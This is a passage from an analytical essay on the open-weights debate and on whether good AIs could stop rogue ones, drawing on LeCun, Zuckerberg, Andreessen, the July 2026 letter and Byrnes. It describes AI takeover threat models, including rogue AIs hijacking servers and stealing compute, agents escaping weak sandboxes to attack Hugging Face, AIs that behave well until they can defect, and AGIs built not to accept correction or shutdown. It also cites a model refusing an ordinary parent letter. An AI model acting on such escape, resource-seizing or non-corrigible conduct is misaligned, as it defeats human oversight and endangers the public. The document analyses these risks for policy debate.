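OpenAI's founders soon found that they needed far more money. In February 2016 Sutskever still thought that massive computing clusters were well worth having but mattered less than the key ideas the field lacked. By June 2017 OpenAI was training an AI to play the video game Dota 2, and he told Musk that the smallest cluster needed to compete had become ten to a hundred times larger. In July he estimated that human-level AI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, and recommended that OpenAI "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". This goal is hard to reconcile with a world of many comparable AIs. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company within the non-profit that could take investors' money and pay them a capped return.

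OpenAI's leading models became hosted services. When Greenspun asked a friend who worked there whether he could download the source code, the friend laughed. In February 2023 Musk complained that he had named the organisation "Open" because it was to be open source, and that Microsoft now effectively controlled it (Fortune, 2023). He later sued, calling OpenAI a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft in his complaint (Fortune, 2024). In reply OpenAI published Sutskever's email and claimed Musk had understood that its mission "did not imply open-sourcing AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or roughly human-level AI). The email supports that narrow point but contains nothing about profits or Microsoft. OpenAI has since moved partway back towards openness. It published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, and Astral Codex Ten lists it among the signatories of the July 2026 open letter in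 favour of open weights.

Alexander, who is now neutral on open weights, corrected his part in the argument in a footnote to his 2026 essay. He explains that he and others objected to OpenAI's original plan before they knew about compute, training or scaling. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with an open model could be "their own frontier lab". He writes that people who download a model today can use it but can't improve on it.

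The correction weakens his argument about the race. In 2015 he gave Dr. Amoral's supercomputer only half a sentence, but it turned out to be the hardest part to get, and publishing a trained model doesn't provide it. "Can't improve" is too strong, since people routinely fine-tune downloaded models, and someone who has the hardware can learn a good deal from a published one. His doubts about whether anyone can control a powerful AI don't depend on what it costs to build.

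The same facts are a problem for Altman's side of the argument. If only a few organisations can afford to train leading models, most of the many AIs he expected to stop bad actors will be copies or modified versions of models those organisations choose to publish. These AIs may share the flaws Bostrom worried about, and they will fall behind if the organisations stop publishing, as OpenAI largely did.

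## LeCun's case for good AIs as police

Yann LeCun became the best-known advocate of the good-AI argument after OpenAI had largely stopped publishing its leading models. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on deep learning. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013 and stayed for twelve years, seven of them as chief AI scientist. There he championed the company's decision to publish the weights of its Llama models.

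LeCun usually makes three claims together: that AIs will obey people because people will design them to, that good AIs will be stronger than any bad AI someone builds anyway, and that control of AI by a few companies is more dangerous than either misuse or rogue AI. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argue that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with ambition. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and use it to pursue a goal, but it doesn't supply the goal. Animals want to survive because natural selection favoured those that did, and among our primate ancestors intelligence also helped individuals dominate others. AI never went through natural selection, so it can be intelligent without wanting to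 survive or rule. LeCun and Zador point out that orangutans are highly intelligent but live mostly alone, and that the females do not seek dominance.

LeCun made the same case to TIME in January 2024. He said that AIs will be subservient because people set their goals, and that nobody would build in a goal of domination or buy a product that had one.

This argument deals with only one reason to fear a takeover. The essay describes HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as turning on its crew to save itself. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun instead said that HAL kills the astronauts because it believes they will interfere with the mission. He called this an example of value misalignment, in which a machine with an objective but no constraint such as "don't kill people" will do damaging things to achieve it. Such a machine can be dangerous without a survival instinct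 or ambition. Whether AIs will be subservient therefore depends less on how they came about than on whether designers can write objectives and constraints that still work in unforeseen situations.

LeCun treats making AI safe as ordinary engineering. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), he and Melanie Mitchell argued in a public debate in Toronto in June 2023 that AI research does not pose an existential threat, against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. He told The Hub (2023) before the debate that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking for safe turbojets in 1930, because nobody had invented human-level AI yet. He said engineers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in isolation, and improve them step by step. If they couldn't make AI safe, they would stop, as governments had stopped trying to build nuclear-powered cars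 and rockets.

A failed model is harder to stop if its weights are open, because nobody can recall the copies. Engineers who expect to learn from failures would need another way to limit the damage.

### Objective-driven AI

LeCun doesn't claim today's leading models are subservient. He told The Hub that large language models, which produce text one word or word-fragment at a time, are "intrinsically unsafe", and bet that something more controllable would replace them within five years. In the World Economic Forum's *Debating Technology*, he said that Meta fine-tunes its open models to behave and has people try to break them, but that this has limits because some prompts take a model into situations its fine-tuning didn't cover.

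LeCun (2023) calls his alternative "objective-driven AI." It has a world model, *f*, which predicts the next state of the world, *f*(*s*, *a*), from the present state *s* and an action *a*. Another component gives each predicted state a cost, *C*, which is low for states the designers want and high for those they don't. To act, the system searches for the sequence of actions that minimizes the total cost of the predicted states, *C*(*s*₁) + … + *C*(*s*ₙ). Guardrails are extra costs that rise when a predicted state breaks a rule.

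Suppose a hospital's defensive agent had this design. Its objective might be to cut off an intruder, with a guardrail against disconnecting a ventilator. If the world model predicted that shutting down part of the network would stop three ventilators, the cost component would score that plan much worse and the agent would look for another. A language model trained to refuse harmful requests might be persuaded to comply, but this agent would check every plan against the guardrail. The protection fails if the world model doesn't predict the effect on the ventilators, or if the cost component doesn't penalise it.

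In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023), the AI researcher Steven Byrnes examined the paper in which LeCun set out the design. LeCun presents the design, both there and in public statements, as a route to AI that is controllable and even kind. Byrnes thought it might be, but only if someone solved a hard problem in what LeCun calls the intrinsic cost module. This is the fixed part of the system that determines what it finds good or bad, much as innate drives make pain unpleasant to people.

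A module meant to make an AI kind would have to recognise when people are doing well. Designers might train it on human-labelled examples, but the planner would then search for whatever scores best, including situations unlike any of the examples. Byrnes imagined an AI that straps people to beds and gives them endless heroin, so that they deliriously thank it for keeping the drip running. A module that had learned to reward signs of gratitude would score this very highly. An AI that was better at planning would also be better at finding such errors in the module's scoring.

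A reader objected that the module's input would be the AI's internal representation of a situation, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make labelling harder, because people would have to judge what the AI was thinking about from a representation they can't easily read. That representation would also keep changing as the AI learned, while the module stayed fixed.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a longer reply by another forum author, suggests changes to the design that might meet Byrnes's objections. It does not claim the result would be provably safe, and notes that other practical approaches can't claim this either. That is a fair defence of the design as a research programme, but not of LeCun's confidence that AIs will be subservient. About six weeks after Byrnes's post, LeCun told The Hub that he had a potential solution to AI safety that nobody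 had built, "so we don't know if it works". A moment later he said he had a solution and so wasn't worried.

Even if the design worked, it would make an AI obey whoever sets its objective. With open weights, that includes anyone who downloads the model and can change the cost component. So LeCun's argument also depends on good AIs being stronger than bad ones.

### Why the good AIs would be stronger

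LeCun told The Hub that if bad actors had powerful AI, good people would have more powerful AI, because they are "considerably more numerous and well-funded". This is the resource advantage from the first section, but LeCun expects the defenders to have better AI as well as more of it.

LeCun's example was social networks' use of AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech. At the World Economic Forum he said that Meta's systems automatically took down 20–25 per cent of hate speech in late 2017 and 96 per cent about five years later, though they probably also removed a good deal of legitimate content. The example shows that defenders can use AI at enormous scale. But Meta owns the network and can inspect and delete any post, while nobody has that kind of control over people running downloaded models on their own computers.

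LeCun's other reason is speed. He told TIME that society could try to keep AI secret and hope that bad people never get it, or open it up as widely as possible so that progress is fast and "the bad guys always trail behind". The good guys would stay ahead, and then "it's my good AI against your bad AI". He made a similar argument about rival countries in July 2025, according to Observer's *Meta’s Yann LeCun Defends Open-Source A.I. Amid Geopolitical Tension* (2025). He said restrictions would only delay their access, and the restricting country would lose the ideas it gets from everyone else.

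But a delay is useful to a defender. If a hospital gets a new model six months before a ransom gang does, it can use those months to find and fix its weak points. LeCun has to argue that secrecy slows defenders more than it delays attackers. This is plausible for basic research, where nobody knows who will have the next idea, but less so for a finished model, because publishing the weights gives both sides the same system on the same day. LeCun drew a related distinction in LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, where he said that publication is most useful for basic research and matters less as work gets closer to a product. He said a developer could also set a higher bar for publishing because of safety, but that this would slow its own progress.

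He also relied on the weakness of current systems. He cited a report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that found that the AI of the time did not make it easier for malicious people to plan biological weapons. He attributed this to models mostly repeating public information, and accepted that future systems were "a different story". For those systems, he argued that good AI would counter bad AI.

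### Police, guns and the monopoly on force

The TIME interviewer, Billy Perrigo, asked what would happen if a person with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. LeCun replied that smarter, good AIs would take down a badly behaved one, whether someone had made it that way deliberately or designed it badly. He compared the good AIs to police and armies.

Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on force, which they wouldn't have in a world of open-source AI. LeCun answered that anyone in the United States can buy a gun. The police might have a legal monopoly on force, he said, but many people have access to "insanely powerful weapons". When Perrigo asked whether that was going well, LeCun said guns were a much bigger danger to people in North America than AI. He added that there were millions of ways to build bad AI, and that the question was whether there was a way for it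 to go right.

LeCun is right that police don't need to be the only people with weapons. They differ from other armed people mainly in their legal authority, along with their numbers, organisation and backing from the courts. A country can have hundreds of millions of privately owned guns and still have a working state. If AI is like this, open weights would not by themselves make policing impossible.

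But the answer leaves out most of what makes police effective. An officer who faces an armed robber can call for more officers, and they can find the robber and imprison him. Someone who attacks a hospital with a downloaded model may be anonymous and in another country. The hospital's agent can block the attack and preserve evidence, but it has no authority to pursue or arrest him. Police also deter many crimes that they would be too late to stop, but deterrence is weaker against people who don't expect to be identified, and weaker still against an AI that doesn't care about punishment.

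American gun ownership is also an odd example for defending wide distribution, since LeCun himself described it as a serious danger. It suggests that a society can survive widespread access to weapons, but with many more deaths than it would otherwise have. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm one person can do. The United States lets civilians buy rifles but not nuclear warheads, because police cannot help once a warhead has gone off. LeCun's answer therefore works if AI remains more like a rifle than a warhead, and he gave no reason in the interview to think it will.

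### A few companies between people and information

LeCun's third claim is about the diversity of AI assistants and doesn't depend on good AIs defeating bad ones. He expects people to ask assistants about nearly everything, perhaps through smart glasses, instead of using search engines or going to the sources. If the assistants come from a handful of companies in the United States and China, those companies will influence what everybody else knows and believes. He told TIME that people need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a diverse press. Most countries can't afford to train their own leading models, but they could adapt open ones to their languages and values.

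LeCun considers concentrated control of AI a greater danger than the others. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he said that keeping AI under lock and key for security reasons would lead to a very bad future in which a small number of companies control people's information. According to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*, he accused the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind of lobbying for rules that would favour their own companies, and said that Hinton and Bengio were giving them ammunition by warning of disaster.

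The case for diversity is his strongest argument for open models, since it doesn't depend on anyone's ability to stop an attack. But an assistant that explains tax law in Vietnamese from a Vietnamese point of view doesn't need to be good at breaking into computers. Diversity therefore supports publishing the most capable models only to the extent that people would refuse to use weaker ones. LeCun thinks they would, because "people will just use the best system that's around".

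### After Meta

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which develops world models. His views on openness and existential risk have changed little since, which suggests he was not simply defending his employer, though he still has a professional stake in alternatives to language models.

He gave the fullest recent statement of them in a keynote speech at UN Open Source Week 2026, which Belshaw (2026) transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. He called the dangers of AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons "very widely overstated" and compared limiting access to AI with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century. He also described Project Tapestry, which he started with colleagues from the AI Alliance, a non-profit that promotes open-source AI. Its partners would train a shared model by exchanging parameters, so each could keep its data private. He had tried and failed to interest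 Meta's leadership in something similar.

In the keynote, LeCun defended openness by arguing that the threat is exaggerated. He did not mention good AIs taking down bad ones, and a small threat would not require an AI police force. If the threat is large, the printing press is a poor comparison, because a book, unlike an AI, cannot carry out the instructions it contains.

He took the same position on the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. De Agostini (2026), in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*, reports that he told *Fortune* he had "zero" worries about such incidents. He said OpenAI's agents had done exactly what they were told and got out because their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were badly designed. He thought such incidents were entirely preventable and that several AI laboratories didn't understand cybersecurity well enough. Better sandboxes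 might well have prevented the attack. But an agent that breaks into another company while following its instructions is close to LeCun's description of HAL. And if leading laboratories can't build a reliable sandbox, his confidence that engineers will make AI as safe as turbojets looks premature.

In November 2026 LeCun accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models and leave him in control. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) also reports Amodei's statement in July that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models, and that such models were a public good if they lacked dangerous capabilities.

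LeCun has softened his position on which capabilities are dangerous. In 2024 he told TIME that language models basically couldn't invent new things. In the UN keynote he said that they could, "a little bit", in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. Breaking into a hospital's network is largely a coding problem, and the attacker can tell at once whether an attempt has worked.

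## Zuckerberg, Nvidia and the balance-of-power case, 2023 to 2026

While LeCun was arguing with other researchers, investors and chief executives began to make a similar case in essays and open letters, often with Washington in mind. They wrote less than he did about how to make AI obey and more about who should have it. By August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was calling the goal a "balance of power", a phrase that PPC Land counted 23 times in one of his essays.

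### Andreessen's defensive AI

In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" on the website of his venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). He listed five fears about AI and dismissed four: that it would kill everyone, that its output would ruin society, that it would take all the jobs, and that it would cause crippling inequality. He agreed with the fifth, that AI will help bad people do bad things.

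He thought existing law covered most of this, since every proposed misuse he knew of was already a crime. He wanted defenders to use AI too to prevent those crimes, because the capabilities that make it dangerous in the hands of "bad guys with bad goals" also make it powerful in the hands of "good guys with good goals". He wanted the effort going into bans to go into cyberdefence, biological defence and hunting terrorists instead. He considered bans hopeless anyway, because anyone can learn to build AI from free courses, and stopping it would take a world government that monitored every computer. He was largely right about how easily people can learn the methods, but he ignored the cost of training a leading model.

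Andreessen gave one worked example of defence, and it doesn't use AI. To counter fake videos, he proposed that people attach cryptographic signatures to real ones. Only the author can produce such a signature but anyone can check it, so it works however good the forger's AI is, unless the forger steals the author's key. Defences like this support his optimism well because they don't require better AI than the attacker has. But someone has to find one for each kind of attack, and signatures won't stop a ransom gang that logs in to a hospital with a technician's real password.

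Andreessen dismissed rogue AI, arguing that AI is not alive, and so has no goals and is no more likely to come to life than a toaster. This is too quick, because a machine can do harm while pursuing a task that somebody gave it, as in LeCun's account of HAL. Andreessen also called Chinese dominance of AI the greatest risk of all, and wanted the United States and its allies to win "global AI technological superiority" rather than have power spread evenly across the world.

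### Zuckerberg from 2024 to 2025

Zuckerberg made his own case in "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published in July 2024 with a new set of Llama models. According to Time, he treated accidents and deliberate misuse separately. He expected open models to cause fewer accidents because more people could examine and improve them, as with open-source software. He relied on governments and other large institutions to keep misuse in check, because they would have the same generation of models as a criminal but far more computing power.

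Suppose a ransom gang can afford to run ten copies of a model and a national cybersecurity agency can run ten thousand. The agency could check every hospital in the country for servers missing updates while the gang searched a handful of them. But it would need permission, and someone at each hospital would have to install the updates.

Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, told Time that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent". He expected authoritarian states to use models like Llama to strengthen their hold on power. He also thought AI-powered attacks were much more dangerous for countries with young institutions and little money. Such a country may have no agency able to run ten thousand copies of a model to defend its hospitals.

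Zuckerberg also argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because most technology companies couldn't protect their weights from Chinese spies. He said closed models would therefore leave leading AI with a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small businesses went without. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group Control AI, replied that Zuckerberg's "solution is to just give it to them for free". Zuckerberg's point is a good one about a state with a large intelligence service. It doesn't apply to a ransom gang, which probably couldn't steal closed weights but can easily download open ones.

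A year later he was more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* (30 July 2025), he wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, took this as a sign that Meta might publish less. She noted that he had said on a 2024 podcast that a significant change in capabilities might make a model unsafe to publish. She also noted that publishing lets rivals copy a company's technology. Meta did turn to closed models after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026). Safety and commercial interests were both reasons to publish less, so it is hard to tell which mattered more.

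The caution fits poorly with his 2024 argument. If institutions with more computing power can always check criminals who have the same model, a more capable model is no reason to stop publishing, because the institutions get it too. Zuckerberg must have thought that this would, or at least might, stop working at some level of capability.

### The letter of July 2026

Twenty-five companies and other organisations published the letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership" on 24 July 2026. Officials in Washington were then debating whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models, especially Moonshot AI's new Kimi K3. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with shepherding the letter. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, promoted it in his first post on X, writing that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg 2026,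 *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*).

Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, Hugging Face, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and the Linux Foundation were among the first 25 signatories. OpenAI and Google, which sell mostly closed models, joined over the following weekend. By 2 August there were 235, including Amazon. Anthropic had not signed, and published its own statement instead.

Most of the letter is about the economy. On security, Microsoft and the other signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because the developer loses control of the weights. But they argue that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of "comparable capabilities" to simulate the threat beforehand, detect it and respond to it.

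This is the parity premise, and it supports less than the signatories want it to. A provider could vet hospitals that need strong models and give them access to a hosted one. The best answer is that, in practice, vetting the thousands of hospitals, water companies and volunteer programmers with something to defend would be slow, and a provider's safeguards can block a defender at the worst moment, as happened to Hugging Face that same month. The signatories also write as though all attackers will have advanced AI whatever anyone publishes, which is true of only some.

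Their other security argument is that a few closed models create "a small number of single points of failure". If every hospital bought its defence from one company, an outage or a bad update could expose all of them at once. Two of the first signatories, Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike, were involved in a failure of this kind in July 2024, when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers, some of them in hospitals. A hospital with its own copy of a model can keep working when a provider goes down, but it would still share the model's flaws with every other hospital that downloaded it.

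### The superintelligent lawyer

Zuckerberg's essay *The Future is for Everyone*, which Meta published on 10 August 2026, is the fullest version of the industry's case. He rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that only a few people should hold it. He also rejects the hope that researchers, given enough time, could perfect one superintelligence that looks after everybody.

He asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong. If everyone had one, he argues, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side often has more skill and money. He makes the same argument about hacking. If only one person had a cybersecurity superintelligence, they could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, every system would become more secure than it is now, because the AIs would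 help harden and update them.

A court suits his argument unusually well because both parties argue the same case, under the same rules, before a judge who can enforce the result. A hospital and a ransom gang have no judge, and the gang can choose whichever of a thousand hospitals is slowest to update. Even in court, two people with the same AI may be unequal if one can pay for it to think longer. Meta plans to offer a free version and auction extra computing power, so the richer litigant might still get better legal help.

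Both thought experiments compare one owner having the AI with everyone having it, as Altman did in 2015. The court would be just as balanced if a few companies rented superintelligent lawyers to the whole public without publishing any weights. Zuckerberg has shown that exclusive possession is dangerous, but to justify open weights he needs a separate argument about what those companies might do with their position.

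He says his cybersecurity claim will be "definitively true" once superintelligence makes most of the world's code verifiably secure. Until then, he wants AI companies to help defenders by lending engineers to the government and giving it copies of new models while they are still in training, so that it can repair critical systems early.

### Agents that take their user's side

Zuckerberg wants each person to have an agent that shares that person's goals rather than the company's. As an example of the alternative, he cites a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardised testing unethical. He accepts that agents need "important legal and safety boundaries". But such an agent, like LeCun's design, would also serve a swindler, so protection from the swindler would have to come from other people's agents.

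He expects the market to make the agents trustworthy. People won't let an agent handle their private affairs unless they trust it, so if billions of people are using and scrutinising such agents, he reasons, "then we will have solved alignment to individuals' interests". This doesn't follow, because people sometimes trust products that don't deserve it. Billions of people joined social networks before anyone knew much about how the networks would affect them. Users are good at noticing when an agent books the wrong flight, but they may have no way to detect one that behaves well only until it has a chance to do otherwise.

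He proposes countering a rogue AI with as many different agents as possible, which would check and compete with each other as people do in an economy. He also wants several leading laboratories whose models have different values, so that they could check each other. He thinks the most dangerous course is for a laboratory to train powerful models and keep them for itself, even for responsible reasons, because nothing outside could then check them. He concedes that an AI improving itself on a fraction of the world's computing power might overtake everyone else combined.

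Bostrom had also listed differing goals among the conditions under which many AIs might make people safer. But Zuckerberg defends distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a principle to protect. If laboratories all train on the outputs of each other's models, those models may come to share too many values and faults for his balance-of-power argument to hold.

He writes that "there is no such thing as a singular benevolent superintelligence" because people's interests conflict, so any single AI would have to favour some values over others and could not be benevolent to everyone. The same is true of every government, and people still distinguish decent governments from cruel ones. His stronger argument is historical: hoping that an absolute power will be kind has gone badly. That is a reason to distrust whoever controls the AI, and perhaps the AI too, but it doesn't show that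 many imperfectly controlled AIs would be kinder.

### Three ways of checking a bad AI

These texts combine three mechanisms that work differently and need different things.

In one version of the balance-of-power argument, found in Zuckerberg's 2024 essay, governments and large institutions use their greater computing power to stop criminals. This requires a state that is competent, well-meaning and able to act quickly. It doesn't require open weights, and would be easier if criminals had worse models than the police.

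Another is rivalry among equals, as with the two lawyers or the competing laboratories. The rivals have to be close enough in strength that none can win outright, and they need a reason to restrain each other. Competing companies will undercut each other's prices, but it is less clear why they would stop each other's AIs from harming a third party. Hosted models could also supply this kind of rivalry if enough laboratories stayed near the frontier.

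The last is review by many people, who can examine a model and find its flaws. The letter's signatories rely on it when they say that a broad community can test open models and develop safeguards for them. It depends much more than the others on published weights, though outsiders can do some testing on hosted models. The best evidence for it comes from open-source software, but nobody can read billions of weights the way programmers read source code, so testers mostly have to try things and see what the model does. Updates are also voluntary, so a hospital will install a safer version but a criminal will keep the old one. Review by many people is therefore a good answer to accidents and possibly to some kinds of misalignment, but a poor one to deliberate misuse.

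Zuckerberg argues in consecutive passages that defenders will have more computing power than criminals, and that widely deployed open-source systems have proven more secure because more people can find their faults. The record of open-source software is evidence for the benefits of review by many people, but it is little evidence on whether a state could police millions of downloaded models.

### Stronger defenders and evenly spread power

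The idea that stronger defenders will police bad actors also conflicts with the idea of rivalry among equals. Zuckerberg writes that defenders "must always have a greater balance of power and resources" than bad actors, and elsewhere that safety requires a balance that favours individuals over companies and governments. A balance of power usually means that no side can dominate the others, but in the first passage he means that defenders have more power and resources than bad actors.

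He could reconcile the two in theory. Suppose the government has 10 per cent of a country's computing power, a few companies have 20, and the public has the other 70. The government would be far stronger than any gang but much weaker than the public as a whole. But a government can direct its 10 per cent at one purpose, while the public's share is used for recipes, homework and small businesses. Citizens would have to act together to check the state, and in practice they do that through courts, elections and a free press. Zuckerberg does compare his balance to democratic institutions, but those work because laws limit the stronger party, whether or not its strength is matched.

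Two of his proposals conflict. He wants a fully private mode in which even Meta can't see what someone's agent is doing, to protect people from the state. He also wants laboratories to help law enforcement identify people who misuse their systems, but a ransom gang would presumably choose the private mode. Early access to unreleased models would give the government an advantage over the public, which he accepts may be needed for a while. He trusts governments more than his warnings about tyranny would suggest. He may be right to, but then his argument depends less on a balance of power among individuals.

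### Critics and commercial interests

Critics of the 2026 essay objected most to its neglect of control. Platformer thought it redefined AI safety as a question of who holds power, even though recent incidents had shown that control of the systems themselves was no longer a theoretical worry. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions. He asked why Meta thought anyone could control something "exponentially smarter" (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). This is a strong objection, because a balance of power among people keeps them safe only if their AIs obey them.

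Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long favoured decentralised AI, shared Zuckerberg's aim but doubted his means. According to Shimabukuro (2026), an article written with AI assistance, Goertzel objected that power can be balanced among a system's users while one company still controls the system. If everyone's agent runs on Meta's computers under Meta's licences, Meta can change them all. Zuckerberg says that he shouldn't be the sole decision-maker and that Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releases. But he also describes Meta as founder-controlled, and a founder with control can usually replace the directors.

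Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), agreed about the dangers of centralisation but called Zuckerberg the wrong messenger. Masnick wrote that Zuckerberg had done more than anyone to close off the open web, and had begun warning about concentrated power at about the time Meta began losing the AI race. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future also supported open-source AI, but warned that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI systems that Meta designed.

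The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that a company's business model helps predict its position. Nvidia sells more chips when more organisations run their own models. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI startups, which benefit from building on free models, and Meta earns its money from advertising. Anthropic and OpenAI earn theirs by selling access to proprietary models, and both were preparing to go public.

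Zuckerberg had made the reverse argument in 2024, suggesting that closed companies warn against open models because they sell access to closed ones. Nvidia answered that the world needs both open and closed models, and that misuse is not unique to open systems. It also started an alliance of more than 25 companies to promote open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Neither side's interests make its arguments wrong, but they do make signatures weak evidence. Google's and OpenAI's signatures may be stronger evidence because the two companies might seem to have something to lose, but they gave up little, since the letter commits nobody to publishing anything.

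On the day his essay appeared, Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a personal computer. Meta had distilled it from Muse Spark, a much larger model whose weights were then closed (Meta's model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, 2026). A company that releases only distilled models decides how far the public will lag behind its best system. Anyone can run and alter Glimmer, but making its successor the same way requires Spark or a similar model.

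Meta narrowed that gap two months later by releasing the weights of Spark itself, with extra safety training and a licence that limits commercial use. Its announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), dated 15 October, suggests running the 816-billion-parameter model at home on two of Apple's most powerful desktop computers, which together can hold a terabyte of memory. Most people will have to rent it from a company with bigger machines. Meta was also preparing a stronger model, known internally as Watermelon, and The Indian Express reported in August that it was unclear whether its weights would be open.

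## The critics' case that good AIs would fail to stop bad ones

LeCun, Zuckerberg and the signatories of the July 2026 letter mostly assume that a defender with a good enough AI will be able to use it. Steven Byrnes, who later criticised LeCun's design, questioned this in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022). He grants his opponents much, including that powerful good AGIs exist, but argues that in many scenarios those AGIs would still fail to stop a rogue one.

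### Why a good AI might still lose

Byrnes gives several reasons why good AIs might fail to stop bad ones. Attack may be easier than defence, people may not trust their good AIs enough, and the defenders may be short of resources. For some disasters, defence may come too late once the bad AI exists.

Attack can be easier than defence even when both sides are equally skilled. In an hour, one arsonist with a can of petrol can destroy a hospital that took hundreds of people years to build. Giving the arsonist and the fire brigade equally good advisers doesn't obviously help the fire brigade more. A defender with far more resources can offset some of the attacker's advantage, but not if the attack does its damage before anyone can respond.

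The trust problem arises even if the good AI deserves trust. An agent strong enough to hunt down a rogue AI could also wreck a country's networks, and its owners can't examine it well enough to be sure that it won't. Prudent owners would therefore restrict it, perhaps by approving each of its actions, while the rogue AI would act without such supervision. Defenders need both loyal AIs and good evidence of that loyalty before an attack, because nobody can run a careful audit in the middle of one.

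Defenders are at a disadvantage in resources partly because careless developers avoid the alignment tax, the extra cost of making AI trustworthy. A rogue AI could also steal computing power instead of paying for it. According to *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, such an AI could spread to any server it hacked and hire people with money from hacked accounts. Defenders can raise money legally, work with the authorities and speak to the public with some credibility, but these advantages would help much more in a long conflict than in one that lasts an afternoon.

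Part of the case for prevention is that an accident becomes more likely as the number of developers grows. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that each developer capable of building a dangerous AI has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of it, independently of the others. With five developers, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is about 5 per cent (1 − 0.99⁵). With five hundred, it is more than 99 per cent. The careful majority can respond to a rogue AI, but their care doesn't make the accident less likely. Someone who downloads a finished model is not in the same position as someone who trains a new one, but the example still shows why a critic might care less about how many AIs are good than about whether the few bad ones can do something irreparable.

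*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, another online post, extends the worry to AIs that all obey their owners. Once many groups have AIs that can improve themselves, each group has to consider that another might hide, improve its AI in secret, and attack. The post treats this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking no matter what the others do, although all would be better off at peace. People often escape such dilemmas when they meet repeatedly, because they can punish a betrayal the next time. That may be impossible here, because whoever attacks first probably wins.

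This depends on one group being able to get far ahead in secret, which Hanson doubted. If hiding gives a group only a small lead, its rivals will survive the attack and can retaliate, so Hanson's reasons for expecting cooperation apply again.

### The drastic options

Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, international coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He thinks three other approaches might, all of them extreme.

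One option is to forcibly prevent anyone from creating AGI. People in the field call a single action that achieves something like this a pivotal act. It would remove the need to fight rogue AIs, but somebody would have to stop every laboratory in the world, including those of hostile governments. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* warns that a pivotal act would be risky or bloody if takeoff is fairly slow. The people most likely to build a safe AGI are also among the least likely to use it this way.

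Another is to let friendly AGIs defend the world without being corrigible, that is, without accepting correction or shutdown by people. This deals with the delay, because such an AI doesn't wait for anyone's approval. But its makers would be relying entirely on having got its values right. They couldn't fix even a modest mistake, and the AI would by design be strong enough to defeat other AIs.

The remaining option is to build an enormous defence against all AGIs after one of them has caused a catastrophe, which could make governments willing to do what they would never do beforehand. This only works if the catastrophe is bad enough to shock governments but leaves them able to act. Alexander thought criminals would probably provide such a warning but a takeover attempt wouldn't.

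Byrnes considers all three unlikely, because building AGIs that are both safe and powerful enough is hard, responsible people are reluctant to use them aggressively, and a flawed attempt could itself be disastrous. His argument is not mainly about open weights, since a closed laboratory can also lose control of an AI, but it weakens the claim that distributing good AIs protects against such an accident. The argument is weakest where it moves from "good AIs would fail in many scenarios" to "only extreme measures would work", because that conclusion requires at least one kind of attack that ordinary precautions can't prevent, contain or repair.

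### When a loyal AI may not act

Reluctance to use good AIs aggressively is the easiest of Byrnes's reasons to overlook, because it can make the defenders fail even when everything else goes right.

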